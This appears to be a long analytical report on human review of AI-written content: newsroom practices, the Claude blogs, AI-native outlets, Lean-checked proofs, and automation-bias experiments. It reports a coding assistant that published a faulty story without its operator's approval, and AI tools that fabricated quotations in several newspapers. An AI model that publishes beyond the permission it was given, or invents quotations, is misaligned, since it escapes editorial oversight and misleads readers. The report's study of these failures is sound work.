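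Nobody can observe a reviewer's attention directly, but there is indirect evidence, including how much time reviewers have for each article. Suppose a website publishes 240 AI articles a day and its policy lists two reviewers, each working eight hours. That gives them four minutes per article. Reading an 800-word article at 240 words a minute takes three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds for checking facts. A regulator can conclude from this that they did not review those articles in the Commission's sense, without knowing what they were thinking. The number of articles is public, and the Code requires signatories outside the media to describe the staff they assign to review.

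Revision histories, which many publishing systems already keep, can provide more evidence of whether a reviewer really checks drafts. If 5 percent of AI drafts contain an error that a competent fact-checker would correct, a reviewer who really checks a hundred drafts will find nothing to correct only about 0.6 percent of the time. A long run of approvals without changes is therefore suspicious, unless the drafts are unusually clean. Colleagues can also provide evidence, because they can see how the reviewer works and a regulator cannot. They may complain to the authorities, as may anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach.

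Publishers also carry much of the burden of proof. The Commission expects those that have not signed the Code to show how they comply, and Reed Smith advises companies to be able to show why they made each judgement. A publisher that keeps no records has little evidence to offer if an authority doubts its account.

These methods work best against websites that publish far more than their staff could read. They are much weaker against a newspaper whose editors have enough time to check but do so half-heartedly. The evidence that would settle such a case is in the newsroom's own files, which may also reveal confidential sources and the reasons for editorial decisions. Giving a regulator unrestricted access to those files would be a worse problem than some missing labels, and under the Code, the commitment on review must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. How far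 authorities will go is unknown. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expected much to depend on how they assess compliance in practice. In August, Reed Smith reported that scrutiny of AI-generated content was still coming mainly from consumer and data protection authorities.

Publishers could run their own test based on the tracking condition. A newsroom could slip drafts with known errors into the review queue, count how many its reviewers stop before publication, and report the count to a regulator without giving the regulator access to its files.

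## Hard cases: AI-written blogs and AI-run newsrooms

Often, one person or system chooses the topic of a published text, another can edit it, and a third can block its publication. Readers know only what the publisher tells them about this process. Two blogs from the AI company Anthropic divided these powers in nearly opposite ways.

### Two blogs by Claude

Claude Explains, a blog presented as the work of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, ran for a few weeks in 2025 and mostly covered coding. Anthropic said that "subject matter experts and editorial teams" improved the drafts with insights, practical examples and context, according to Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude*. The company also influenced the choice of topics. It told Futurism that the blog was a "pilot" and that it was exploring ways to combine users' requests for tips with "some marketing goals".

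If that description is accurate, Anthropic's staff had editorial control, but readers could not see how they had used it or how much of each post they had changed. The blog's introduction, which Mousicos quotes, described Claude as "writing on every topic under the sun". On Reddit, one user dismissed the posts as "just edited Claude outputs", and another argued that if Claude needed a human to tell it what to write, "it's not writing its own blog".

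How much this matters depends on why someone is reading. A programmer who wants working code benefits from an expert's corrections, whoever gets the credit. But Anthropic also called the blog a demonstration of how human expertise and AI can work together, and anyone judging that needs to know what each contributed. Heavy editing improves the post, but readers then can't judge the model's own writing unless the company also publishes the drafts.

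Anthropic soon took the blog down and redirected its address to the company homepage. By then, more than 24 other websites had linked to the posts. Anthropic gave no reason for the closure, and companies end marketing pilots for many reasons, so the closure is poor evidence that the design failed, although Futurism treated it as an embarrassment.

Claude's Corner has a different purpose, which is to give a retired model a place to share its writing. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after "retirement interviews" in which staff asked the model about its preferences. It expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, and staff suggested a blog. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review each essay and post it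 by hand, but they would not edit it and would have a high bar for vetoing anything. Anthropic also said that the model does not speak for the company.

Staff write the prompts, so they can influence the topic even when the model appears to choose it. Anthropic planned to experiment with prompts ranging from very minimal instructions to ones that include past essays, news or company updates. A prompt full of news makes an essay about the news more likely, so readers would need to see the prompt to know how freely the model chose its subject.

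Anthropic's staff can stop an essay but have given up the power to change one, so they lack editorial control as the European Commission defines it. They would presumably still publish a weak argument or a bad poem. The restraint makes sense because Anthropic wants to find out how the model will use the blog, and an edited essay would be worse evidence of that.

The policy works less well for errors of fact. Suppose an essay on AI safety gives a wrong account of a real accident. A reviewer who notices must either veto the essay, which Anthropic wants to do rarely, or publish a statement they know is false. A note beside the essay would correct the error without changing the text.

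Staff had more control over Claude Explains, but its readers knew less about who had written what. A publisher can therefore have firm editorial control without being open about authorship, or the reverse.

### Five newsrooms built around AI agents

Staff at both blogs saw each post before it went out, but some news organisations have dropped even that step. An AI-native newsroom is an outlet built around AI agents that gather, write and check stories, with few or no human staff. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a feature for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reports that the database Jindex.ai lists about 30 of them worldwide. Kahn interviewed people behind five of them.

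| Outlet | What a person does before publication | What can stop a story |
|---|---|---|
| Journal Métro, Montreal | The editor-in-chief verifies every AI draft | The editor-in-chief |
| Tucson Daily Brief, Arizona | The founder edits and approves higher-stakes reports; nobody reads the morning roundup | The founder, for the reports he reads |
| Moj Kraj, Croatia | The developer runs a system that scores drafts | A score below the threshold |
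| RuntimeWire, United States | The founder sets the standards and decides what the system may publish automatically | The founder, or safeguards he designed |
| Redazione Zero, Italy | The publisher writes the rules and reads no story in advance | AI verifiers |

Journal Métro is the closest to an ordinary newspaper. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), Olivier Robichaud, its editor-in-chief and only human employee, verifies each draft. Abu-Fadel's article, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, is a summary of Kahn's feature that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. Robichaud is the only person at the paper who can notice a mistake, but if he checks the substance of each draft, he has editorial control by any definition.

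Tucson Daily Brief reserves human review for the stories that seem to need it. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, runs the site in his spare time. His software transcribes streamed council meetings and drafts a report, which he checks against the transcript, edits and approves. He considers the drafts about 90 percent ready. The transcription software can get Spanish-language names wrong, so a draft that matches its transcript may still contain errors. The morning roundup, which draws on other outlets' reporting and on official releases, goes out without human review.

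De Leon had intended to decide what ran, but a coding assistant was technically able to publish without him. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026), an article by an AI journalist working under human editorial review, reports that at least once the assistant published a feature, on proposed school closures, without De Leon's specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already taken off the list. De Leon took the feature down and later published a new one under the old link, but didn't tell readers that it replaced a faulty story. The assistant now needs his express permission for any change to the public site.

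Moj Kraj, a site that covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources, relies heavily on a score to select drafts for publication. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores drafts on qualities that include neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 drafts a day reach the threshold. The high rejection rate is little evidence of accuracy unless the score measures accuracy, since a neutral report can still contain a wrong date.

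In November 2026, Moj Kraj published an obituary that gave the wrong day of death for a Croatian film educator. Two sources disagreed about the day, and Moj Kraj's software found support for Friday but missed the source that gave Saturday. Jauk corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him. A check that only looks for a source supporting each sentence will always miss this kind of error, so catching it requires a search for evidence against the sentence as well.

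RuntimeWire, which the technologist Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, is built for speed. Merket noticed in a live transcript from the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI had revealed details of how its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He decided this was news and fed the transcript to his system, which compared it with official materials and records of earlier incidents. The first version of the story appeared about six minutes later, three hours before Wired's. A person chose the topic, but the six minutes had to cover research, writing and checking, so any human reading of the result must have been brief.

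Every story on RuntimeWire carries Merket's byline, on the grounds that he answers for all of them. Readers usually take a byline to mean that the named person wrote the story, or at least did the reporting. Abu-Fadel notes that all the outlets Kahn examined label AI-generated work, so readers don't have to rely on the byline alone. Tucson Daily Brief's labels are more specific. The label on a report about a city council meeting names the model that drafted it and the person who edited it, and the label on a listing of a restaurant's food permit states that no model was involved.

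Redazione Zero has gone furthest in removing people from daily decisions. Each morning, one agent running on an Anthropic model and another on an OpenAI model gather news independently. Automated checks filter what they find, and the system chooses and writes the stories under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers then fact-check the articles and can block them. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, does not select, review or approve stories before publication.

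The charter prohibits crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosage information, and it requires that minors never be identifiable. Readers can challenge an article and receive a response within 48 hours. Salmeri decides on corrections and withdrawals himself because, he says, "the system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct". He had published four corrections by October 2026, including one over a fact-check that the system had misinterpreted.

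The daily editorial is an unusual attempt at openness, but a model explaining a choice may give plausible reasons that played no part in it. In Khan and colleagues' tests, some models' stated preferences among outlets were a poor guide to their choices. Readers would learn more from a list of the stories the system rejected.

All five operations are small, and nobody has independently audited their accuracy, so the comparison shows how they distribute decisions but not which makes the fewest errors. The model may still spread. *Automating local news* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports on a company that lets one-person newsrooms automate their writing, publishing and marketing. De Leon is testing his own service, which finds official sources for local sites and turns them into a draft edition, but the person who runs each site decides what to publish.

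### The 722 manuscripts

News is hard to verify partly because no procedure settles whether a story is true. Mathematics has such a procedure for proofs, so it is the best case for replacing a human reader with a machine.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model to the code-sharing site GitHub. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them because of errors less than 24 hours later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover roughly 9 percent of them.

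OpenAI supplied the problems and could withhold or withdraw any manuscript, and readers knew that a model had written the manuscripts. No outside expert had read most of them on the day of release, so in effect OpenAI left much of the reading to the field after publication. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

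About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An author using Lean, a proof assistant, writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or earlier results. A single invalid step makes the whole proof fail, however plausible it looks. Lean checks whether a proof is correct better than a human referee, who may be tired or may trust a familiar-looking argument.

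A person is still needed to confirm that the formal theorem is the one described in the manuscript. Natural numbers are the counting numbers with zero, and Lean's subtraction on them never goes below zero, so that 2 − 3 comes out as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of this statement:

for all natural numbers a and b, a − b ≥ 0

The statement is false in ordinary arithmetic, where 2 − 3 is −1. The proof contains no error, but anyone who said in English that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result would be wrong. Research mathematics uses far more elaborate definitions, and a small mistake in one of them can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

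A machine-checked proof can replace the slowest part of the reading. A specialist might need weeks to read a long proof, but much less time to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the abstract. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new, whether the paper credits earlier work and whether it is worth reading, none of which Lean tests. A publisher that had a person make that comparison and these judgments, and left the proof to Lean, would be exercising real editorial control, even if nobody had read the proof.

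Readers have to rely on ordinary scrutiny for the remaining manuscripts, about 400, which have no checkable code. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the release, but that figure reflects one day of checking and is best treated as a minimum. TechSpot reports that researchers objected to OpenAI's keeping the model closed. This matters less for the formal proofs than it would in most sciences, since anyone can check them without access to the model. It matters more for claims about how the model works or how often it fails.

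Redazione Zero's verifiers occupy the same place in the pipeline as Lean, but Lean applies fixed rules to a complete argument, while an AI verifier judges incomplete evidence and can be wrong in the same way as the writer. Some parts of a news story allow something closer to proof. A program can recalculate a percentage, add up votes or compare a name with an official register. Tucson Daily Brief's permit listing comes close to this. It also addresses the equivalent of Lean's statement problem by distinguishing between a restaurant having a food permit, which the record establishes, and the restaurant opening.

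### Rules in advance or review of each story

If news has no equivalent of Lean, a publisher who wants to stop reading every story needs another way to keep control, and Merket and Salmeri both propose one. Merket says his editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, when he builds the system, sets its priorities and standards, and designs the safeguards that halt publication. Salmeri puts it more starkly: "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." On this view, an editor controls a publication by writing its rules beforehand and correcting its mistakes afterwards.

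This approach has several advantages. Moj Kraj drafts about 100 stories a day about places that few reporters visit, and many of those places might get no coverage if an editor had to read every story before publication. It is also easier to hold a publisher to public rules than to an editor's private judgement. If Redazione Zero publishes a court report, a reader can point to the clause it breaks, whereas a reader who dislikes an editor's decision at a conventional paper can only disagree with it. A ban on a whole category also works at any volume. A tired editor may let through a story that identifies a child, but a working rule applies equally to every story.

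Defenders can add that the editor-in-chief of a large newspaper doesn't read every story either, yet nobody concludes that she has no control, because she hires people, sets standards and answers for the results. The comparison is only partly fair, because she delegates to desk editors who do read the stories and can stop one for a reason that nobody wrote down. A desk editor who grew up near one of the schools on a closure list, for example, might remember that the district had reprieved it. Salmeri delegates to verifiers that work from his rules and their training, so if a story contains an error that neither covers, no human editor is reading who might notice it.

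De Leon's experience at The Raytrace, his video-game news site, shows how such rules develop. He let software take over some decisions he used to make himself, including whether to email a company for comment. Two requests about the same story went to a game company's merchandise help desk, and a third concerned a story he had already dropped. He then added checks that the address is a press address and that no request to the same company is already open. If the model can't decide, the email stays in the drafts folder. These rules are sensible, but he wrote them after the emails had gone out, and discovering a missing rule this way would do far more harm if the mistake were a false statement about a living person.

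Rules also need interpreting. If a factory explodes and prosecutors open an investigation the next day, Redazione Zero's system has to classify the story as crime reporting or not. Salmeri wrote the ban on crime reporting, but he finds out that the system has misapplied it only after publication.

Correction afterwards prevents less harm than it might seem to. Suppose that someone reports a share q of a site's errors, and that a share d of an article's readers have already read it by the time the correction appears. If few of them come back, the share of misleading readings that correction prevents is

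q × (1 − d)

If readers report half of all errors, and 80 percent of the audience has read the article before the correction, then correction prevents 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, of readers' exposure to errors. A reviewer who catches only 30 percent of errors before publication prevents three times as much. Using both methods prevents 37 percent, since the site can still correct what the reviewer misses. These figures are invented, but news loses its audience quickly, so the share of readers who see an article before its correction will often be high. For example, Moj Kraj's obituary appeared on 21 November, and Jauk updated it on 23 November.

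The value of q varies with the subject. The Croatian Film Association knew when its colleague had died and had a reason to write in. But a reader who knows the right figure may never see an error in the drainage budget of a village of 300 people. Hardly anyone asks for a correction to a story the system never ran, so this method doesn't address the omissions that make proposal bias hard to detect.

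For the same reason, Redazione Zero's four corrections are hard to interpret. They could mean that the verifiers work well or that few readers check. Checking a random sample of published stories by hand would distinguish between the two explanations. If a competent fact-checker found no serious errors in 100 stories, Salmeri could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of all published stories contained one. This would take far less work than checking every story, and the result would not depend on reader complaints.

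Salmeri concedes part of the case for human review in his own charter. He says its strictest rules cover the areas where his responsibility is greatest, and he has chosen not to publish in those areas at all. A wrong name in a court report can damage someone for years, and a wrong dose can injure a reader before any correction appears. He does not trust advance rules and AI verifiers to handle such stories, and he is probably right. But an outlet run this way cannot cover the courts, and court coverage is among the more useful things a local paper provides.

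Rules and corrections seem adequate for texts in which errors are minor, easy to notice and easy to reverse, such as a list of links to other outlets' stories. Tucson Daily Brief sorts its output on roughly this principle. Sorting is difficult because a text can look routine and still matter a great deal to the people in it. An obituary follows a standard form and seldom causes controversy, so a system that sorts by topic could easily treat it as low-risk, even though the family would consider an error in it serious.

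## Why reviewers approve mistakes

Journal Métro has its editor-in-chief verify every AI draft because the paper counts on him to catch the AI's errors. Most promises of human review rest on the same expectation. The argument that approval makes an AI text safe to publish has four premises:

1. Knowledge: the reviewer knows what is correct or can find out.
2. Attention: the reviewer looks closely at the text.
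3. Detection: a reviewer who looks closely notices the error.
4. Power: a reviewer who notices an error can stop or change the text.

The argument needs all four, and partial failures multiply. Let k be the share of errors that the reviewer has the knowledge to recognise, a the share of those that she looks at closely, d the share of those that she then notices, and p the share of those that she can keep out of print. The approval gate then stops this share of all errors:

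k × a × d × p

If each premise holds 90 percent of the time, human approval stops about 66 percent of errors, and about a third reach readers. The 90 percent figure is invented to illustrate how a newsroom can do fairly well on each premise and still publish many mistakes. Even if every premise always held, reviewers would catch only errors in the text, because approval cannot restore a story or source that the AI left out.

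### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, particularly weakens reviewers' attention and their ability to detect mistakes. In its review of earlier research, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false that the AI produced. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem that the AI missed.

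Both kinds of error could happen with the AI draft on bus fares that gave a 25 percent rise as 20 percent and invented a quotation from a passengers' group. An editor who approves the quotation because it reads well commits an error of commission. If the newspaper also runs a checker model that flags the quotation but not the percentage, an editor who fixes the quotation and leaves the percentage alone because nothing flagged it makes an error of omission. A checker model can therefore help an editor fix some errors but make them less likely to find the rest.

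The underlying problem is older than language models. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes people who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills decline without use, so the operator is out of practice when the machine fails. An editor who has stopped writing budget stories may likewise forget where they tend to go wrong.

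Some people defer to machines, but others show algorithm aversion, preferring human judgement even when an algorithm does as well or better. Experiments are needed to find out which tendency is stronger when people check an AI's work, and by how much.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and business travel.) The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control which were wrong and in what way. Each person checked ten answers, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

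The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Half saw three correct answers at the start, and half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Participants judged about two thirds of the seven answers correctly. They would have scored 43 percent by accepting every answer and 57 percent by rejecting every answer, so reading the tables gained them only about ten points over rejecting everything.

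Requiring people to supply the right value when they rejected an answer made them reject fewer answers and let more errors through. This matters for publishing because approval usually takes one click, while rejection means rewriting a passage or explaining what is wrong with it. Overall accuracy was still slightly higher with the requirement (68 percent, compared with 66 percent without it), because people who had to type a correction also rejected fewer correct answers. Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that took account of participants' characteristics. A publisher would not weigh the two mistakes equally, because approving a wrong figure may mislead thousands of readers, while querying a correct one takes only a phone call.

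Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three answers made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task, but they concede that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Either way, telling reviewers to be more careful probably won't help much.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a separate survey of 1,230 of the participants. People with favorable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong answers and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a concern for newsrooms that give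 the checking to their keenest users of AI, as many naturally would.

The kind of error mattered most in whether participants caught it. They caught 82 percent of slips such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of cases where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted, for example that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. Participants also didn't slow down when an answer was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong answers and 55 on right ones.

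This result counts against the knowledge premise more than the attention premise. An editor checking a draft against the council's papers will probably notice if it gives the new bus fare as £2.05 instead of £2.50. But if the draft says the rise affects all passengers when it affects only those paying cash, every number still matches the papers, and she needs to know how fares work to see the problem.

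### How far checking labels resembles editing

Beck and colleagues studied a form of data labelling in which people review an AI's answers before anyone uses them to train or test other systems. Editors who approve AI suggestions do similar work, since they also receive a finished suggestion and can accept it without effort. But the tasks differ enough that the study's figures are a poor guide to how many errors editors miss.

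An editor has some advantages over the crowdworkers in the experiment. She usually knows more about her subject than they do about emissions accounting, she can call someone to check a claim, and her reputation suffers if the paper prints nonsense. But she also has more to check. The participants had one claim with the evidence beside it, while an 800-word draft may contain thirty claims, and the evidence for some of them may be an interview she never heard. Errors may also be rarer in her work. More than half of the scored answers in the experiment were wrong, but if only one draft in twenty contains an error, a reviewer gets used to finding nothing. The experiment had only ten screens, too few to show how that affects attention, and Beck and colleagues name its length as a limitation. It also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions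 caused.

Hazra and colleagues studied a task closer to editing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, kept 297 in the analysis, and gave each person three abstracts along with extracts from the papers. Some participants received the published abstracts and others received versions written by GPT-4o. Participants had to edit each abstract until reviewers would accept it, and they earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one.

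When participants didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI's versions than in the human ones (roughly 245 against 310). They also found the AI's versions more readable, and they edited less when they found an abstract easy to read. Participants with doctorates instead edited the AI's versions more heavily. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience in academic writing may have helped them look beyond readability.

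Light editing can still be careful, and it did no visible harm in this experiment. Reviewers accepted 71 percent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 percent of the edited human ones, a difference that could be chance. The experiment counted changes to the text but did not measure how many errors participants missed. It suggests that all but the most experienced people edit fluent prose less, which is a problem when a model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Telling participants that an abstract came from an AI did not make them edit it more. If anything, they changed slightly less.

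*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed five student journalists as they used a tool called ReelFramer to turn written articles into scripts for short news videos. An editor reviewed the first version of all 26 videos and traced each fault to its source. Of the 15 major faults, which meant refilming the whole video, 11 came from the AI, as did 15 of the 19 minor ones.

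The students had learned the faulty lines and spoken them on camera. Asked why they had kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", which no reporter would normally offer as a source, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." This counts against the detection premise, because the students had read the text about as closely as anyone can. The researchers saw the same acceptance among professional journalists.

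The figures should be interpreted with care because the AI drafted most of the scripts, so it would have caused most of the faults even if the students had been excellent critics. Most faults involved tone or clarity, and the most common major fault was an upbeat, promotional tone. The editor who counted the faults also knew which tool the students were using. However, the editor caught the faults before publication, and the students improved. One student had to reshoot her first video completely, make small changes to the next three, and change nothing in her last two. The editor said that by then the students could partly anticipate what the tool would suggest.

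### Research that confirms the error

A conscientious reviewer who doubts her own knowledge will look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works, as part of research on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. They were concerned with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what a person already believes. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before starting her research may look for evidence that the answer is right.

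In one experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4, knowing that most but not all were right. They then researched the questions online, half of them with GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and the advice gave no overall advantage.

An editor who searches for "council bus fares 20 percent rise" could have the same experience. The search will return real pages about the fare rise that seem to support the draft, and she may stop before reaching the one that gives both prices. She would then be more confident in the mistake than if she had only skimmed the draft, because she spent time checking it. A newsroom that measured diligence by time spent or pages opened would rate her as diligent.

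A second experiment, with 192 participants, used difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall, because doubting the model's answers also led them to reject some correct ones.

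Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 study, in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. Much of that success could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. If so, they improved the results by contributing knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. They had not necessarily become good at questioning the model, since on factual questions those who went beyond a single exchange with it were less likely to answer correctly. The models in these studies are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones that a non-specialist can't recognise either.

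### Four Norwegian newsrooms in an election

If knowledge matters this much, a newsroom that hands more work to AI needs to keep people who know the subject. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) studied whether newsrooms do this. They followed Norway's two main broadcasters, NRK and TV2, and its two largest tabloids, VG and Dagbladet, before and after the parliamentary election of September 2025. They held 13 interviews with nine people, four of them managers in charge of AI. They chose an election because editors are especially careful then, so a failure found during the campaign would probably also occur at quieter times.

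All four newsrooms required a person to approve AI content before publication, apart from clearly marked exceptions, and all had trained their staff. The managers relied heavily on professional instinct. Dagbladet's manager said that source criticism "should be part of the spinal cord". VG went furthest in encouraging use of the tools, telling journalists to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague.

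In party selection quizzes, voters answer questions about political issues and learn which party is closest to their views. The quizzes are among the most influential things these newsrooms publish in an election year. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. Journalists used AI to search and summarise party programmes and to suggest questions. At VG, Dagbladet and TV2, the people in charge of the quiz had never made one and had little experience of political journalism.

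TV2 gave the job to a student intern because its experienced political reporters were busy elsewhere. She had been active in politics and had training in assessing AI output. When an answer looked wrong, she asked the tool a follow-up question, but when it looked right, she didn't always check it. She said four or five errors ended up in the quiz because she hadn't checked properly or had got a definition wrong. Her method was reasonable for someone short of time, but it could only catch errors she knew enough to suspect.

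The AI had also written a question using the phrase "working capital", and she missed the fault because she didn't know that the phrase is associated with opponents of the wealth tax in Norway's debate over it. She removed it after an economics journalist noticed it when the draft went round for comments.

Reisjå and Løvlie point out that this rescue depended on the economics journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting that journalist's judgement, and the newsroom employing someone who knew the subject. Extensive use of AI could weaken all three, most obviously if managers cut staff or raise output because the tools save time. Trust is at risk because staff don't know who is using AI for what. The journalist who made Dagbladet's quiz compared the answers of two AI systems and checked the facts where they disagreed. Colleagues then reviewed the quiz, but he did not know whether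 they had used AI for the review. If they had, one model's mistake could have passed two apparently independent checks.

Reisjå and Løvlie call the result a "GenAI Catch-22". Newsrooms need human expertise to monitor AI, but journalists build that expertise by doing the work that AI now does for them. Reisjå and Løvlie draw on Bainbridge, whose operators already had skills that they could lose, whereas an intern who starts her career by checking summaries of party programmes may never acquire the knowledge that comes from reading the programmes themselves.

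The interviews make this risk plausible but don't show that it has happened. Ten months is too short to observe a newsroom losing its skills, and nobody tested the journalists' knowledge at the beginning or end. TV2's use of an intern is also a familiar staffing choice, though Reisjå and Løvlie think she might not have got the job without AI. AI may even help journalists build expertise. The Dagbladet journalist said it saved him so much time on routine rewrites of other outlets' stories that he could do more of his own reporting. The effect depends largely on which tasks a newsroom hands over to AI, since rewriting a story from the Daily Mail probably teaches a reporter less than reading a party's budget.

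NRK's experience supports the knowledge premise because the reviewer best able to judge the AI's suggestions ended up using the fewest. NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, had planned to use AI extensively. He gave it up after finding that it made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already expanded the quiz on the assumption that AI would help, which left him with "an insane amount of work".

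### Mistakes that passed a person

Published mistakes show the premises failing outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often, because errors that reviewers stop seldom make the news. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, can include only errors that somebody found.

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times ran a story by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not said it; an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The story appeared in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, and the paper corrected it on 1 May. A reader had questioned the quotation on social media the day after publication,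 according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

The problem was inattention rather than lack of knowledge, since a bureau chief can find out what a party leader said in a speech. The newspaper said in its note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The editors had a harder task because they saw what looked like an ordinary quotation supplied by a senior colleague. An editor who doesn't know that AI supplied a line has little reason to treat it differently from one in the reporter's notebook.

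The technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake in February 2026, when it published quotations that an AI tool had fabricated and attributed to a real person. In its retraction, *Editor's Note* (2026), the site said that it had for years covered the risks of relying too much on AI and that its written policy reflected them. Few newsrooms can have known more about hallucinations, but a reviewer who knows that models invent quotations still has to check each quotation against what the source said.

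The Sacramento Bee's mistake is harder to blame on inattention. Its owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites stories for different audiences, and company policy requires the original reporters to review the results. In April 2026 the tool rewrote a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the accounts of different women. The reporters missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), even though they had written the original and were best placed to know what each woman had said.

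Familiarity may have made the problem worse. A reporter who has worked on a story for weeks expects to recognise every detail, and in this sentence every detail probably was familiar, just attached to the wrong person. Of the four premises, detection is the most likely to have failed here, although nobody outside the paper knows how closely the reporters read. In McClatchy's milder account, the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. The paper removed the line without a correction.

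Chris Bacon, editor of the Cody Enterprise, a newspaper in Wyoming, may not have known that he had any AI text to review. In 2024 a reporter new to journalism used AI in his stories, which included quotations from people who had never said them. Bacon wrote that he "failed to catch" the AI copy and the false quotations, and that "it was my job" to do so, according to Fortune (2024). Even a careful reader can't spot an invented quotation if it sounds like something the speaker would say. To find out, Bacon would have had to call the person quoted or ask for the recording, which editors seldom do for a routine story by their own staff.

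Summaries are a particular risk because they take much longer to check than to read. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment at the Daily Beast, a political tabloid, with AI-written news summaries of about 150 words, known there as "cheats". The experiment had guardrails, but an error got through. An editor can read 150 words in under a minute and find them sensible, but she has to go back to the full story to know whether they are true. A tool that saves time on writing creates pressure to skip that step.

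### When staff can't refuse

In all these cases, somebody at the newspaper could have stopped the text. The power premise fails when the people who know about the mistake do not decide whether to publish.

In July 2023, G/O Media, which then owned several popular American websites, published AI-generated articles on some of them. One, on the science fiction site io9, was a list of Star Wars films and series that contained errors. James Whitbrook, an editor at io9, learned of the article about ten minutes before it went live, according to a report on Techyes. The Verge reported him as saying that nobody at io9 had edited the article or helped publish it. The staff were well qualified to check a list of Star Wars films, but their knowledge made no difference because the company had not given them the power to approve or reject the article.

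Ten minutes might have been enough to spot a mistake in the list, but noticing an error protects readers only if the person who notices it can act on it. G/O Media's editorial employees told the reporter that they had nothing to do with the rollout. Some did not know that AI stories had appeared on the sites where they worked.

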